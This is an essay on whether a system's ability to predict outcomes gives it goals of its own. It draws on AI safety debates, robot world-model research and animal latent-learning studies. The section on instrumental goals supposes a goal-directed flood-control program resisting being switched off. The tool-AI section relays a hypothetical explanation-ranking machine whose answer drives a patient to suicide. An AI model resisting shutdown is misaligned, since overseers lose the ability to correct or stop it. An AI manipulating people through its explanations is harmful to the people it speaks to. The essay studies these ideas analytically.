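# Does the ability to predict outcomes make a learning system pursue goals of its own?

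## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning systems predict many things, such as the next word of a text, the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather. Some can also predict what would happen if someone took one action rather than another. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether this ability leads a system to pursue goals of its own. Some expect that a system which predicts the results of actions well enough will start to favour some results and work towards them. Others hold that a system can predict results without preferring any of them, and that engineers can build such a system. The disagreement matters because many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous start from the assumption that it already has goals.

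Suppose a water authority trains a program on forty years of rainfall and river records. An engineer enters today's readings and a setting for the gates of a dam, and the program returns a probability for each possible river level in the town downstream. The forecasts are excellent. The program gives a 90% chance that the high street floods with the gates at one setting and a 5% chance at another. It computes both figures in the same way, and nothing in the code marks either outcome as better.

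What would the authority have to add before the program wanted the town dry? The inference from prediction to goals runs through six claims:

1. The system predicts what would follow from each available action.
2. It ranks those outcomes as better or worse.
3. It acts on the ranking.
4. The ranking is consistent, so that the choices it produces do not contradict one another.
5. The ranking persists from one task to the next.
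6. The ranking is the system's own.

The engineer could add a ranking in an afternoon by giving each river level a cost in money and having the program list the gate settings from cheapest to most expensive. The program would still not move the gates. It would act if she then connected it to the gate motors so that they applied the cheapest setting. Its ranking might still lack consistency. If three departments each contributed a cost rule, the combined rules might favour half-open gates over closed ones, closed over fully open, and fully open over half-open. The ranking might also lack persistence, since she could clear the cost table every morning and type in a new one. Even if she left the same consistent table in place for twenty years, one could still say that the goal is the authority's and that the program merely carries it out.

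A system need not acquire these features in order. The float valve in a cistern keeps the water at a set level without predicting anything. People can hold circular preferences for years. So anyone who argues from the first claim to the last has to give a reason for each claim in between.

### Parts and goals

A *predictor* is a system that outputs the probability that something is or will be true. The flood program is a predictor. It also has a *world model*, the learned part of a system that computes what would happen if a given action were taken in a given situation. Some predictors have no world model in this sense. For example, a program that forecasts rain from pressure charts doesn't take an action as input.

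An *evaluation* is whatever ranks predicted outcomes as better or worse. It may be a cost table, a reward signal, a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) or a target state such as "river below two metres". A *planner* is a procedure that searches for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high under an evaluation. *Competent optimisation* means reliably finding actions that score well on a given evaluation, whoever supplied it.

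*Steering* means bringing about a particular kind of outcome despite varied obstacles. The program steers if it opens another gate when one jams and keeps the river low in both wet and dry years. An observer on the bank could notice this without knowing anything about the code, but would have to look inside the program to find an evaluation or a planner.

The word "goal" also covers three different things. A *task goal* is set by a prompt, a user or a program, and the system drops it when the task ends. The engineer tells the program to hold the river under two metres until six in the morning, and the program stops at six. A *standing goal* persists across tasks and contexts and can conflict with the task goal. The program would have a standing goal if the engineer told it the next day to drain the reservoir for repairs and it held water back to keep the river low. An *own goal* is a standing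 goal that also belongs to the system according to some theory of agency. A mother's wish that her children do well is an ordinary example, though philosophers disagree about what makes it hers. The example is human because using a machine would assume an answer to this report's question.

### Intelligence by definition

Some definitions of intelligence settle the question by their wording. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions and found that most involved the idea of success. They reasoned that success implies some goal and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Under this definition, a system without goals has no intelligence to measure.

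Their formal version is a weighted sum over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments get more weight than complicated ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects simplicity as the justification for the weights.

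V is the important term for this question because the reward reaches the agent from outside. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it because each agent would then have only one. They wanted a tester to be able to convey the goal, much as an animal trainer does with food. A high score on their measure is therefore evidence that an agent can competently optimise for goals somebody else set. Although the definition mentions "goals", a high score gives no reason to expect the agent to have a standing goal, let alone one of its own.

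Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without any objective. They wrote that it might exist "in an abstract sense", but that nobody could observe it and it would have no practical consequence. That seems wrong about the flood program, since anyone can check its forecasts against the river and the town can use them. A defender of the definition could answer that accuracy is the program's goal, and that it does well in an environment that rewards accuracy. This would fit Legg and Hutter's hope of measuring prediction algorithms as well as dogs and robots. But then having a goal would mean little more than doing well on a test that somebody chose.

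Other definitions of intelligence are based on accurate modelling. One of the six that Chen (2026) compares in *On the universal definition of intelligence* equates intelligence with the ability to predict. Under that definition, if two people foresee rain, the one who takes an umbrella is no more intelligent than the one who leaves it at home. Weather and earthquake forecasting systems also count as intelligent. Chen considers both results flaws in the definition and proposes adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Benefit presupposes that some outcomes are better than others, so the amended definition again depends on evaluating outcomes.

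*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an online essay, argues that Legg and Hutter defined competence rather than intelligence. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, but few people would call it less intelligent. A commenter on the essay would call a system very intelligent if it only observed the world and formed highly accurate beliefs about it, with neither the ability nor the desire to change anything. Legg and Hutter's own anthology, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), contains definitions of both kinds, including "Achieving complex goals in complex environments" and the ability to process information properly.

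Two people can therefore agree on every fact about every machine and still disagree about whether intelligence requires goals. Asking about prediction avoids some of this disagreement, because a forecast is right or wrong however they define intelligence.

### Which goals, and whether any

The best-known philosophical claim in this area is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about calculating the digits of pi.

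The thesis concerns which goal an intelligent agent may have. Every point on the graph represents an agent with a goal, so the thesis does not address whether an intelligent system will have goals at all, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It is also a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligent machine any goal one likes. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because this definition includes both prediction and planning, the thesis does not settle whether a system could predict without planning.

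A neighbouring idea does bear on it. Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire has to be present as well. If Hume was right, no quantity of forecasts amounts to a preference, and the flood program needs something besides its world model before it can want anything. That would leave open how the extra thing might arrive. An engineer could write it in deliberately, or a training process could produce it with nobody intending to. (The orthogonality thesis does not need Hume. Bostrom argues that it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate, for instance if an agent's standing desires were strong enough to override them.)

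An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because reaching it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and keeping one's current final goals, would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

It matters whether prediction brings goals with it because goals can give a system a reason to preserve itself. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can do more for that goal if it is still running. A flood program with a standing goal of keeping the town dry would therefore have a reason to prevent the engineer from switching it off, while one that only returns probabilities would have none, however good its forecasts. Task goals fall somewhere between, since they give a system a reason to keep running until the task ends, whether that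 takes a night or ten years.

### Tool AI

The question took a form close to its present one in a 2012 exchange. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent. According to the later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he had already raised the alternative, "tool AI", in a 2011 discussion with the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn.

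Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user takes it or asks for another. He described an agent and a tool as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it, together with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. He wrote that speaking of the tool as "wanting" something was a "category error".

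Karnofsky's tool has an evaluation and a planner as well as a predictor. The planner searches for the highest-ranked action, and the tool differs from an agent only in that it doesn't carry that action out. This distinction is clear but fragile, because whoever has the tool can turn it into an agent by changing one instruction. Karnofsky knew that some software can run either way. IBM's question-answering system Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky claimed that ranking and acting are separable in nearly all existing software and probably would be in a much more capable machine. He also thought people should expect such a machine to work as a tool by default, since practically all software could run that way and usually did.

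Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code, and Yudkowsky counted four components it needed that nobody had explained how to build. These were a component that determines what the user wants, a world model, a planner that finds good plans without checking every possible action, and a component that explains the chosen plan to the user.

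Yudkowsky's argument relies most on this last component. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. The machine has to select what to show her, so it needs a way to evaluate explanations. Suppose it ranks them by what people do after reading them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

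The argument depends on a machine that chooses its words by predicting how the reader will react. A program that prints its best route in a fixed format doesn't do this, and Google Maps is fairly close to such a program. But fixed formats suit simple answers, and much of what people would want from a machine smarter than they are would not be simple. Yudkowsky showed that "only display the result" can hide a second ranking, in which the machine compares the effects of displaying different things. He did not claim to have shown that tool AI was impossible, and he allowed that it might turn out to be the right proposal.

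Yudkowsky has since taken a firmer position on capable machines in general. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Learning to Want*, an online companion to a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things, because wanting is an effective way to get things done. By contrast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that intelligence and agency can be separated. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would learn to explain its data and answer questions without pursuing goals.

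These positions are not quite opposites. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to mean that a machine behaves as though it wants things, reliably steering towards certain outcomes by anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. They leave open whether it has anything like human desires or feelings, so a machine could fit their description without having a goal of its own. Their claim is about machines that do impressive things, while Bengio and colleagues write about a machine that answers questions. Bengio and colleagues propose several measures to keep agency from emerging in that machine, so they do not assume it will stay free of goals without help.

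The conflict becomes direct if answering a hard enough question is itself one of the impressive things. Yudkowsky had argued before 2012 that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky quoted this argument in the part of his essay reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He found it vague and thought it didn't account for ordinary software, which picks out answers all the time. If Yudkowsky was right, though, a program might need goals to become a good enough forecaster, before anybody had connected it to a gate.

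## How a forecast becomes a choice

To turn its forecasts into a gate setting, the flood program needs a calculation that combines the world model, the evaluation and the planner. Anyone can do it by hand for a small example.

The world model receives a situation and an action, and returns a probability for each possible outcome, written p(outcome | action). The evaluation receives an outcome and returns a number, U(outcome), which is higher for better outcomes. This number doesn't depend on how likely the outcome is. The planner receives the list of available actions. For each one, it multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

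EU(action) = Σ p(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Decision theorists call this sum the expected utility of the action. The planner returns the action with the highest sum.

Suppose the dam has one gate. With the gate open, the flood risk is 2% and the reservoir stores 40 units of water. With it closed, the risk is 20% and the reservoir stores 100 units. The engineer gives one point for each unit of water and subtracts 1000 points for a flood. Opening the gate then has a 98% chance of scoring 40 points and a 2% chance of scoring −960, for an average of 20. Closing it averages −100, so the planner opens the gate. A quicker way to get each average is to subtract 1000 times the flood risk from the water stored.

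In a drought, the engineer might take off only 100 points for a flood. The planner would then close the gate:

| Gate | Flood risk | Water stored | Score if a flood costs 1000 | Score if a flood costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2% | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| Closed | 20% | 100 | −100 | 80 |

The same forecasts lead to opposite choices in the two cases. The choice changes when the penalty for a flood is about 333 points, and no amount of rainfall data could show whether a flood is worse than losing 333 units of water.

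The forecasts still affect the choice. If a flood loses the program 1000 points, closing the gate becomes the better choice once the risk of a flood with the gate closed falls below 8%. So someone who sees the gate open can't be sure why. The program may give floods a very large penalty, or it may give them a fairly small one and wrongly put the flood risk of closing the gate at 70%.

Without the evaluation, a program can only print the forecasts in the table. It chooses nothing, even though it has the same information as the two programs that chose. With the evaluation but no planner, it could also print the scores, and somebody would have to compare them. That comparison is easy with two settings. But a dam with ten gates, eight settings per gate and a new decision every hour has 8^240 possible plans for a single day, a number with 217 digits. No program can score them all, so a useful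 planner has to find good plans while checking very few.

Without the world model, the evaluation can still score last night's river level. The program could try settings at random and repeat the ones that scored well. Researchers call this kind of trial and error model-free reinforcement learning. It can work very well, but here the program would have to cause some floods before it could learn to avoid them.

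The three parts need not be separate pieces of code. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" loosely, including for models that generate future observations and actions together. Zhu argues that a single model can both predict the world and select actions through conditional prediction, which means predicting some facts given others. For example, a model trained on the dam's records could predict the river level from the gate setting. It could also predict the gate setting given that the high street stayed dry. That condition then serves as the evaluation, and somebody still has to supply it. The predicted setting may also be a poor choice, because it is the one operators tended to use before dry nights, which isn't necessarily the safest.

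### Why forecasts converge and destinations need not

Suppose two companies use the same records to build programs that forecast floods. As the programs improve, their forecasts should become more alike. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why, based on how forecasts are graded.

An obvious method is to award points equal to the probability that the program gave to whatever happened. This encourages exaggeration. If the chance of a dry night is 80%, a program that reports 80% earns 0.8 points on dry nights and 0.2 on wet ones, for an average of 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the points from wet nights.) Reporting 100% earns an average of 0.8, so training would push the program to report more certainty than is justified.

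The logarithmic scoring rule fixes this by awarding the logarithm of that probability instead. All the scores are then zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. If the true flood risk is 20%, a program that reports 20% averages −0.50. Reporting 50% averages −0.69 and reporting 2% averages −0.80. A program that reports 0% gets a score of minus infinity the first time the town floods. In general, if the true probability is p and the program reports q, its average score is

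p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p, so a program does best by reporting the true probability.

Other scoring rules, such as one based on squared error, also reward honest forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the logarithm because splitting a question into parts doesn't change the total score. Suppose a program gives a 50% chance of rain and a 40% chance of a flood if it rains, which implies a 20% chance of both. If both happen, scoring the two forecasts separately gives the same total as scoring the joint forecast, because the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.4 add up to the logarithm of 0.2.

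The convergence has limits. It assumes that both programs have the same information, and a company with an extra gauge upstream will rightly give different forecasts. A world model also makes predictions that nobody checks. If the gate stays open on Monday, no one finds out whether closing it would have flooded the town. So two programs could agree about every setting the operators have tried and still disagree about one they have never used.

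The scoring rule also gives no extra credit when the town stays dry. A program that correctly predicted a flood with 90% confidence gets the same score as one that correctly predicted a dry night with 90% confidence. Because the rule ranks forecasts by accuracy, a program can't improve its score by preferring one river level to another, as long as the forecasts don't affect the river.

Data can correct a system's forecasts, but nothing similar corrects how it evaluates outcomes. With more data, both versions of the dam program would forecast better, and each would get better at acting on the penalty it assigns to a flood. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to generals on opposite sides of a war, who may be equally skilled and still want different things. They write that "accuracy converges; steering does not." They acknowledge that skill in steering may converge and only the destination is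 left free, since a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will go. They also cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which separates a consistent chooser's beliefs from its utility function.

This argument depends partly on Yudkowsky and Soares's ethical assumption that no destination is objectively correct. A philosopher who believes in moral facts might expect well-informed minds to agree about those too, but the logarithmic rule wouldn't explain that agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think very good prediction itself requires steering, so they don't conclude that a superintelligence could safely stick to forecasting.

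### One world model, many goals

Engineers have built robots in which the forecasts and the goals come from different sources. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model for a robot arm in two stages. In the first, a video model trained on more than a million hours of internet video learned to predict compressed descriptions of the hidden parts of clips, rather than their pixels. This stage did not link the scenes to a robot's commands.

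For the second stage, the researchers froze this model and trained a smaller predictor on top of it, using under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor takes a description of the current image, the position of the arm and a movement, and returns a description of the next image. They trained it only to reduce the difference between the predicted description and the real one. They used no rewards and no labels for which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded, and they kept failed attempts in the data.

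A person supplies the goal later as a photograph, for example of the gripper holding a cup. The planner then samples possible movements, and the predictor computes the image each would produce. The evaluation is the distance between the predicted image and the goal photograph, both in compressed form. The planner keeps the closest candidates, samples new ones around them and repeats. The arm makes the best movement the planner found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. In one set of trials, the planner used 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per movement.

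Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded movements and doesn't plan. The success rates below are averages over the two labs:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
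| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also swapped in a world model based on a video generator called Cosmos, keeping the same kind of planner and evaluation. The arm still reached its target in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and placed it. Cosmos took four minutes per movement even with a tenth of the samples, so this isn't a clean comparison of forecasting quality. But the swap does show that engineers can replace the world model in such a system without changing the goal. They can also change the goal photograph on its own.

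The separation is incomplete. The people who operated the arm in the training videos had goals, and the data contains traces of those goals. The evaluation also depends on the predictor's training, since the video model determines which images count as similar. People also did much of the long-range planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers list planning over longer periods as an unsolved problem, partly because prediction errors build up with each step.

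The planner in V-JEPA 2 has to search again before each movement. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduces a method, called forward-backward representations, that does this work during training. The method uses the fact that the total reward a system can expect is a sum over future states. Each state contributes its reward multiplied by the time the system will spend there, with sooner visits counting for more. The time spent depends on how the world works and how the system behaves, and someone else can supply the reward later.

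The system learns two functions, F and B. Roughly, F describes where an action leads and B describes how to reach a state. Their product estimates how much time the system will spend in that state. When a person specifies a reward, the system multiplies each stored state's reward by B for that state and averages the results to get a list of numbers, z. It then picks the action for which F(state, action, z) · z is largest. Touati and Ollivier proved that with perfect training this gives the best possible behaviour for any bounded reward, with no further planning.

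Real training is imperfect, and a short list of numbers can't capture every reward. The system treats a reward unrelated to anything in B as zero. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) reports a later test in which the method reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning when it learned from good stored data.

This system has no real task during training, but it practises on random values of z, each of which stands for some reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore classes the method as only "pseudo reward-free". The finished system can act on a huge range of goals, and the z it receives determines which one.

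In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the method to control a real humanoid robot. An operator can specify a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy, and the same network carries out each request without retraining. In simulation, the version suitable for a real robot averaged 221.9 on the reward tasks. An idealised version with full information about the robot's body scored 299.3 in an easier simulation.

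Li and colleagues' system also has preferences that the operator doesn't set. During training, the engineers penalised movements that might damage the robot and rewarded movements that resembled recordings of people. These penalties and rewards shaped the system's behaviour for every request, and they could conflict with a request for an awkward pose. They come closer to a standing goal than the operator's request does, but the engineers added them deliberately, and forecasting didn't produce them.

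### Why capable agents need world models

These robots have world models, or something close to them, because engineers trained them to predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

Their theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. It takes a goal as input and always responds the same way to the same goal and history. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

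The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time when the best agent would succeed 80% of the time. If the agent meets this standard for some n greater than 1, an observer can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

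√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose closing the gate has a 20% chance of causing a flood and δ is 0.1. The error in the agent's model of that chance is guaranteed to be at most about 30 percentage points for goals of depth 5, 9 points at depth 50 and 2 points at depth 1000. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because at depth 50 the error for a 2% risk could be 3 points, more than the risk itself.

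In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. To learn the flood risk, the observer could set this goal: "Either raise a red flag now and have at most r floods in the next ten closures, or raise a green flag now and have more than r." The best agent raises the flag for whichever result is more likely. If the risk is 20%, the chance of at most one flood in ten closures is 38%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. The agent therefore raises the green flag when r is 1 and the red flag when r is 2. From that switch, the observer can work out that the risk is between about 16% and 26% without looking inside the agent. Goals covering more closures would narrow the range.

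Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for goals about the immediate next state even if no usable estimate of these probabilities can be recovered from its behaviour. To keep the town dry tonight, an agent only has to pick the gate setting with the lower flood risk. It would make the same choice whether the risks were 2% and 20% or 40% and 41%.

They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. When an agent did well on average, the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from its choices, and the error shrank as the agent mastered longer goals. This suggests the theorem may be relevant to imperfect systems, although 20 states is a very small environment.

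In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For the random agents, δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt list two other conditions under which agents must learn world models: being able to adapt to enough changes in the environment, and having rational preferences about interventions in it.

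All of these results start with an agent and show that it has a world model. A system can still have a world model without being an agent. The program that prints the dam's table, for example, contains the probabilities but has no policy. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three calculations. Planning works out behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a world model and behaviour, and their own method works out a world model from behaviour and a goal. Each calculation needs two inputs, so a world model alone is not enough to work out either a goal or behaviour.

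The theorem tests an agent on goals that someone else assigns, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does, so an agent need not have a standing goal to pass. An agent determined to keep the town dry would fail because it would do badly when assigned the goal of flooding it. An agent with a standing goal could still pass if that goal never interfered with the assigned ones, or if it mattered only in situations that the test left out.

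A system can also have a good world model and fail the test because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues note. The theorem shows that the behaviour of an agent that passes contains enough information for somebody else to reconstruct a world model. It does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

Finding a world model in an unfamiliar system could be evidence of agency, though not proof. The evidence would be strong if only systems trained to achieve goals had world models. V-JEPA 2 weakens it, because its predictor learned the effects of a robot's movements without any training to achieve goals.

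Richens and colleagues give some support to people who worry about capable predictors. They point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good behaviour for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. Someone who has such a model and a strong enough planner needs only to add a goal. Their theorem also suggests that someone who wants a predictor could extract one from an agent by giving the agent enough goals and watching what it does.

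## Animals and patients that learn outcomes without acting on them

The engineers who built a robot arm could supply its forecasts and its goals separately, but animals already have motives. When a hungry rat learns where the corridors of a maze lead, its behaviour usually reflects both its knowledge and its hunger. Experimenters have found ways to separate the two in rats and mice, and strokes and other brain injuries sometimes have a similar effect in people.

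### Rats in an empty maze

Many psychologists in the 1920s held that animals learn by reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more likely when a reward follows it. On this view, a rat that finds nothing at the end of a maze has little to learn from. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested the idea in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and the groups differed in when they found food in the box at the end:

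| Group | Food on days 1–10 | Food from day 11 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Yes | Yes | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No | No | Fell slightly |
| Fed late | No | Yes | Fell slightly, then sharply on day 12 |

The rats in the late group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so they couldn't use that knowledge until day 12. That day they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) adds that they later did better. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze, since the always-fed rats had improved only gradually over many meals. The late group must have learned most of the route during the ten days without food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

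The never-fed rats also improved a little, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* points out, so something in the empty maze may have rewarded them. *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of the latent learning experiments, describes a study in which MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore an empty maze for two days. The rats came to avoid its blind alleys, and the researchers concluded that escaping from a dead end was also rewarding.

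Buxton's 1940 experiment partly answered this objection. Buxton put rats into a maze and took them out at varying points, so that no single box became the way out. After three nights of exploration, each rat went hungry for a while, ate a few bites in the food box and then started again from the entrance. The rats that had explored could find their way back to the food.

Other attempts failed. Croake lists six successes and two failures among experiments that introduced food after a series of unfed runs. Among those that began with free exploration, Croake lists nine successes and two failures, although one of the nine successes fell short of statistical significance. Croake attributes some failures to details such as the use of dry food, which appeals less to a thirsty rat than the wet mash in the original experiment. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, but given these counts,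 Croake's conclusion that latent learning is real under careful controls seems reasonable.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often overstated what latent-learning experiments had shown. Jensen considers it an error to say that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, or that behaviourist theories could not explain them. Under pressure from these results, Clark Hull, a leading reinforcement theorist, added a separate term to his theory for the motivating effect of an incentive.

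If an incentive affects how readily an animal acts on what it has learned, as Hull accepted in his revision, then learning and acting are different things. Even if a small hidden reward did teach Tolman and Honzik's rats the maze, they knew the way to the box for days before they made full use of it.

The form of that knowledge is less clear. Tolman later called it a "cognitive map". Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's article through later psychology badly distorts its meaning. The rats may have had something less like a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models them as learning, for each place, how often they would soon be in every other place. This is close to what the function F computes in Touati and Ollivier's method. Such knowledge depends on how the animal moved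 while exploring, which would help explain why some kinds of exploration prepare rats better than others for finding food later.

### Changing what the rat wants

Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry from the start, so their desire for food was not new on day 11, when they learned where to find it. A stricter test changes the animal's needs while keeping the facts the same, much as the engineer changed the penalty but kept the flood forecasts.

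In 1951, Thistlethwaite let rats explore a Y-shaped maze twice a day for six days. The maze had wet mash at one end, but the rats had already eaten and drunk their fill. He then kept them without food for 22 hours and put them back in the maze. Significantly more of them went to the end where they had found mash than chance would predict. Rats that had found mash on only one of their two daily runs did as well as those that had found it on both.

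The knowledge wasn't always so flexible. Spence and Lippitt trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a maze with food at one end and water at the other. When the rats were later made hungry or thirsty, they chose the correct end. The next day, the hungry rats were made thirsty and the thirsty rats hungry, and they failed to switch ends. In a similar experiment by Kendler, the rats failed to choose the correct end from the start, but the experiment used only 12 animals, so the result is weak evidence either way.

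Tolman and Gleitman obtained a clearer result by making one of the outcomes bad. Their rats visited two boxes at the ends of a maze nine times each and always found food. The researchers then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and shocked it in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back, and 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the box where they had received the shock. If each rat had chosen at random, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 13,000 experiments.

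No rat had received a shock in the maze, so none could have learned by trial and error to avoid that turn. Each rat had to combine what it knew about where the turn led with what it had since learned about the box. The rats had found food throughout their training, so this experiment isn't evidence of learning without reward. It does suggest that a rat can still know where an action leads after its evaluation of the destination has reversed.

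### Mice without dopamine

All these rats had working appetites. Researchers have to interfere with the brain to test whether an animal can learn about food without an appetite.

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and it has long been associated with reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes three components of reward that people tend to conflate. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting something, *wanting* is the motivation to go and get it, and *learning* is finding out what leads to it. A healthy mouse that finds food, eats it and returns the next day shows all three, so watching it does not reveal which depends on dopamine.

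*Dopamine in the Brain*, a review of research on reward and addiction, describes a 2005 experiment in which Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues tried to separate learning about outcomes from acting on them. They used mice with a genetic change that left them without dopamine. The mice had to find food in a T-shaped maze. When given L-dopa, a drug that the body converts into dopamine, they performed about as well as ordinary mice.

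Testing the mice without dopamine was harder, because a mouse that doesn't look for food gives no sign of whether it knows where the food is. The researchers therefore gave some mice caffeine before training, which made them active without dopamine, and they explored the maze and found the food. On a later day, the researchers gave the same mice L-dopa and tested them again. The mice showed that they had learned where the food was while their brains contained no dopamine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or to learn about it.

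The experiment is stronger evidence that mice can learn about a reward without dopamine than that they can learn about it without wanting it. The caffeine may simply have made the mice restless, so that they came across the food by moving around. In that case, they learned about the reward without being drawn to it. But caffeine may also have restored some of the missing motivation by another route, and the experiment can't rule this out because nobody knew how caffeine worked on these mice.

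Other evidence suggests that dopamine does matter for learning. Some neuroscientists think that brief bursts of it help the brain learn which actions lead to rewards. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* reports that mice with a genetic change that disrupted these bursts were slower than ordinary mice to learn which arm of a T-maze held food. They were also slower when the food moved between the arms at random and a visual cue marked its location.

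These mice had less dopamine overall as well as weaker bursts, and either difference could have caused the delay. Slow improvement in a maze can also come from slow learning or weak motivation, as Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats had shown. Robinson and colleagues separated the two by restoring dopamine before the final test. Together, the two experiments suggest that a mouse can learn where food is without dopamine, though normal dopamine may still speed up that learning.

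### Patients who act when prompted

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement and motivation. Damage to them on both sides of the brain can leave a person able to act but with almost no initiative. The neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues called this loss of psychic self-activation, and it is also known as auto-activation deficit. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes patients who rarely move or speak unprompted, lose interest in activities they used to care about and report that their minds feel empty. Outside stimulation, such as someone talking to them, temporarily reverses this. In long-term studies, patients' ability to start things for themselves does not significantly recover, and some patients get worse.

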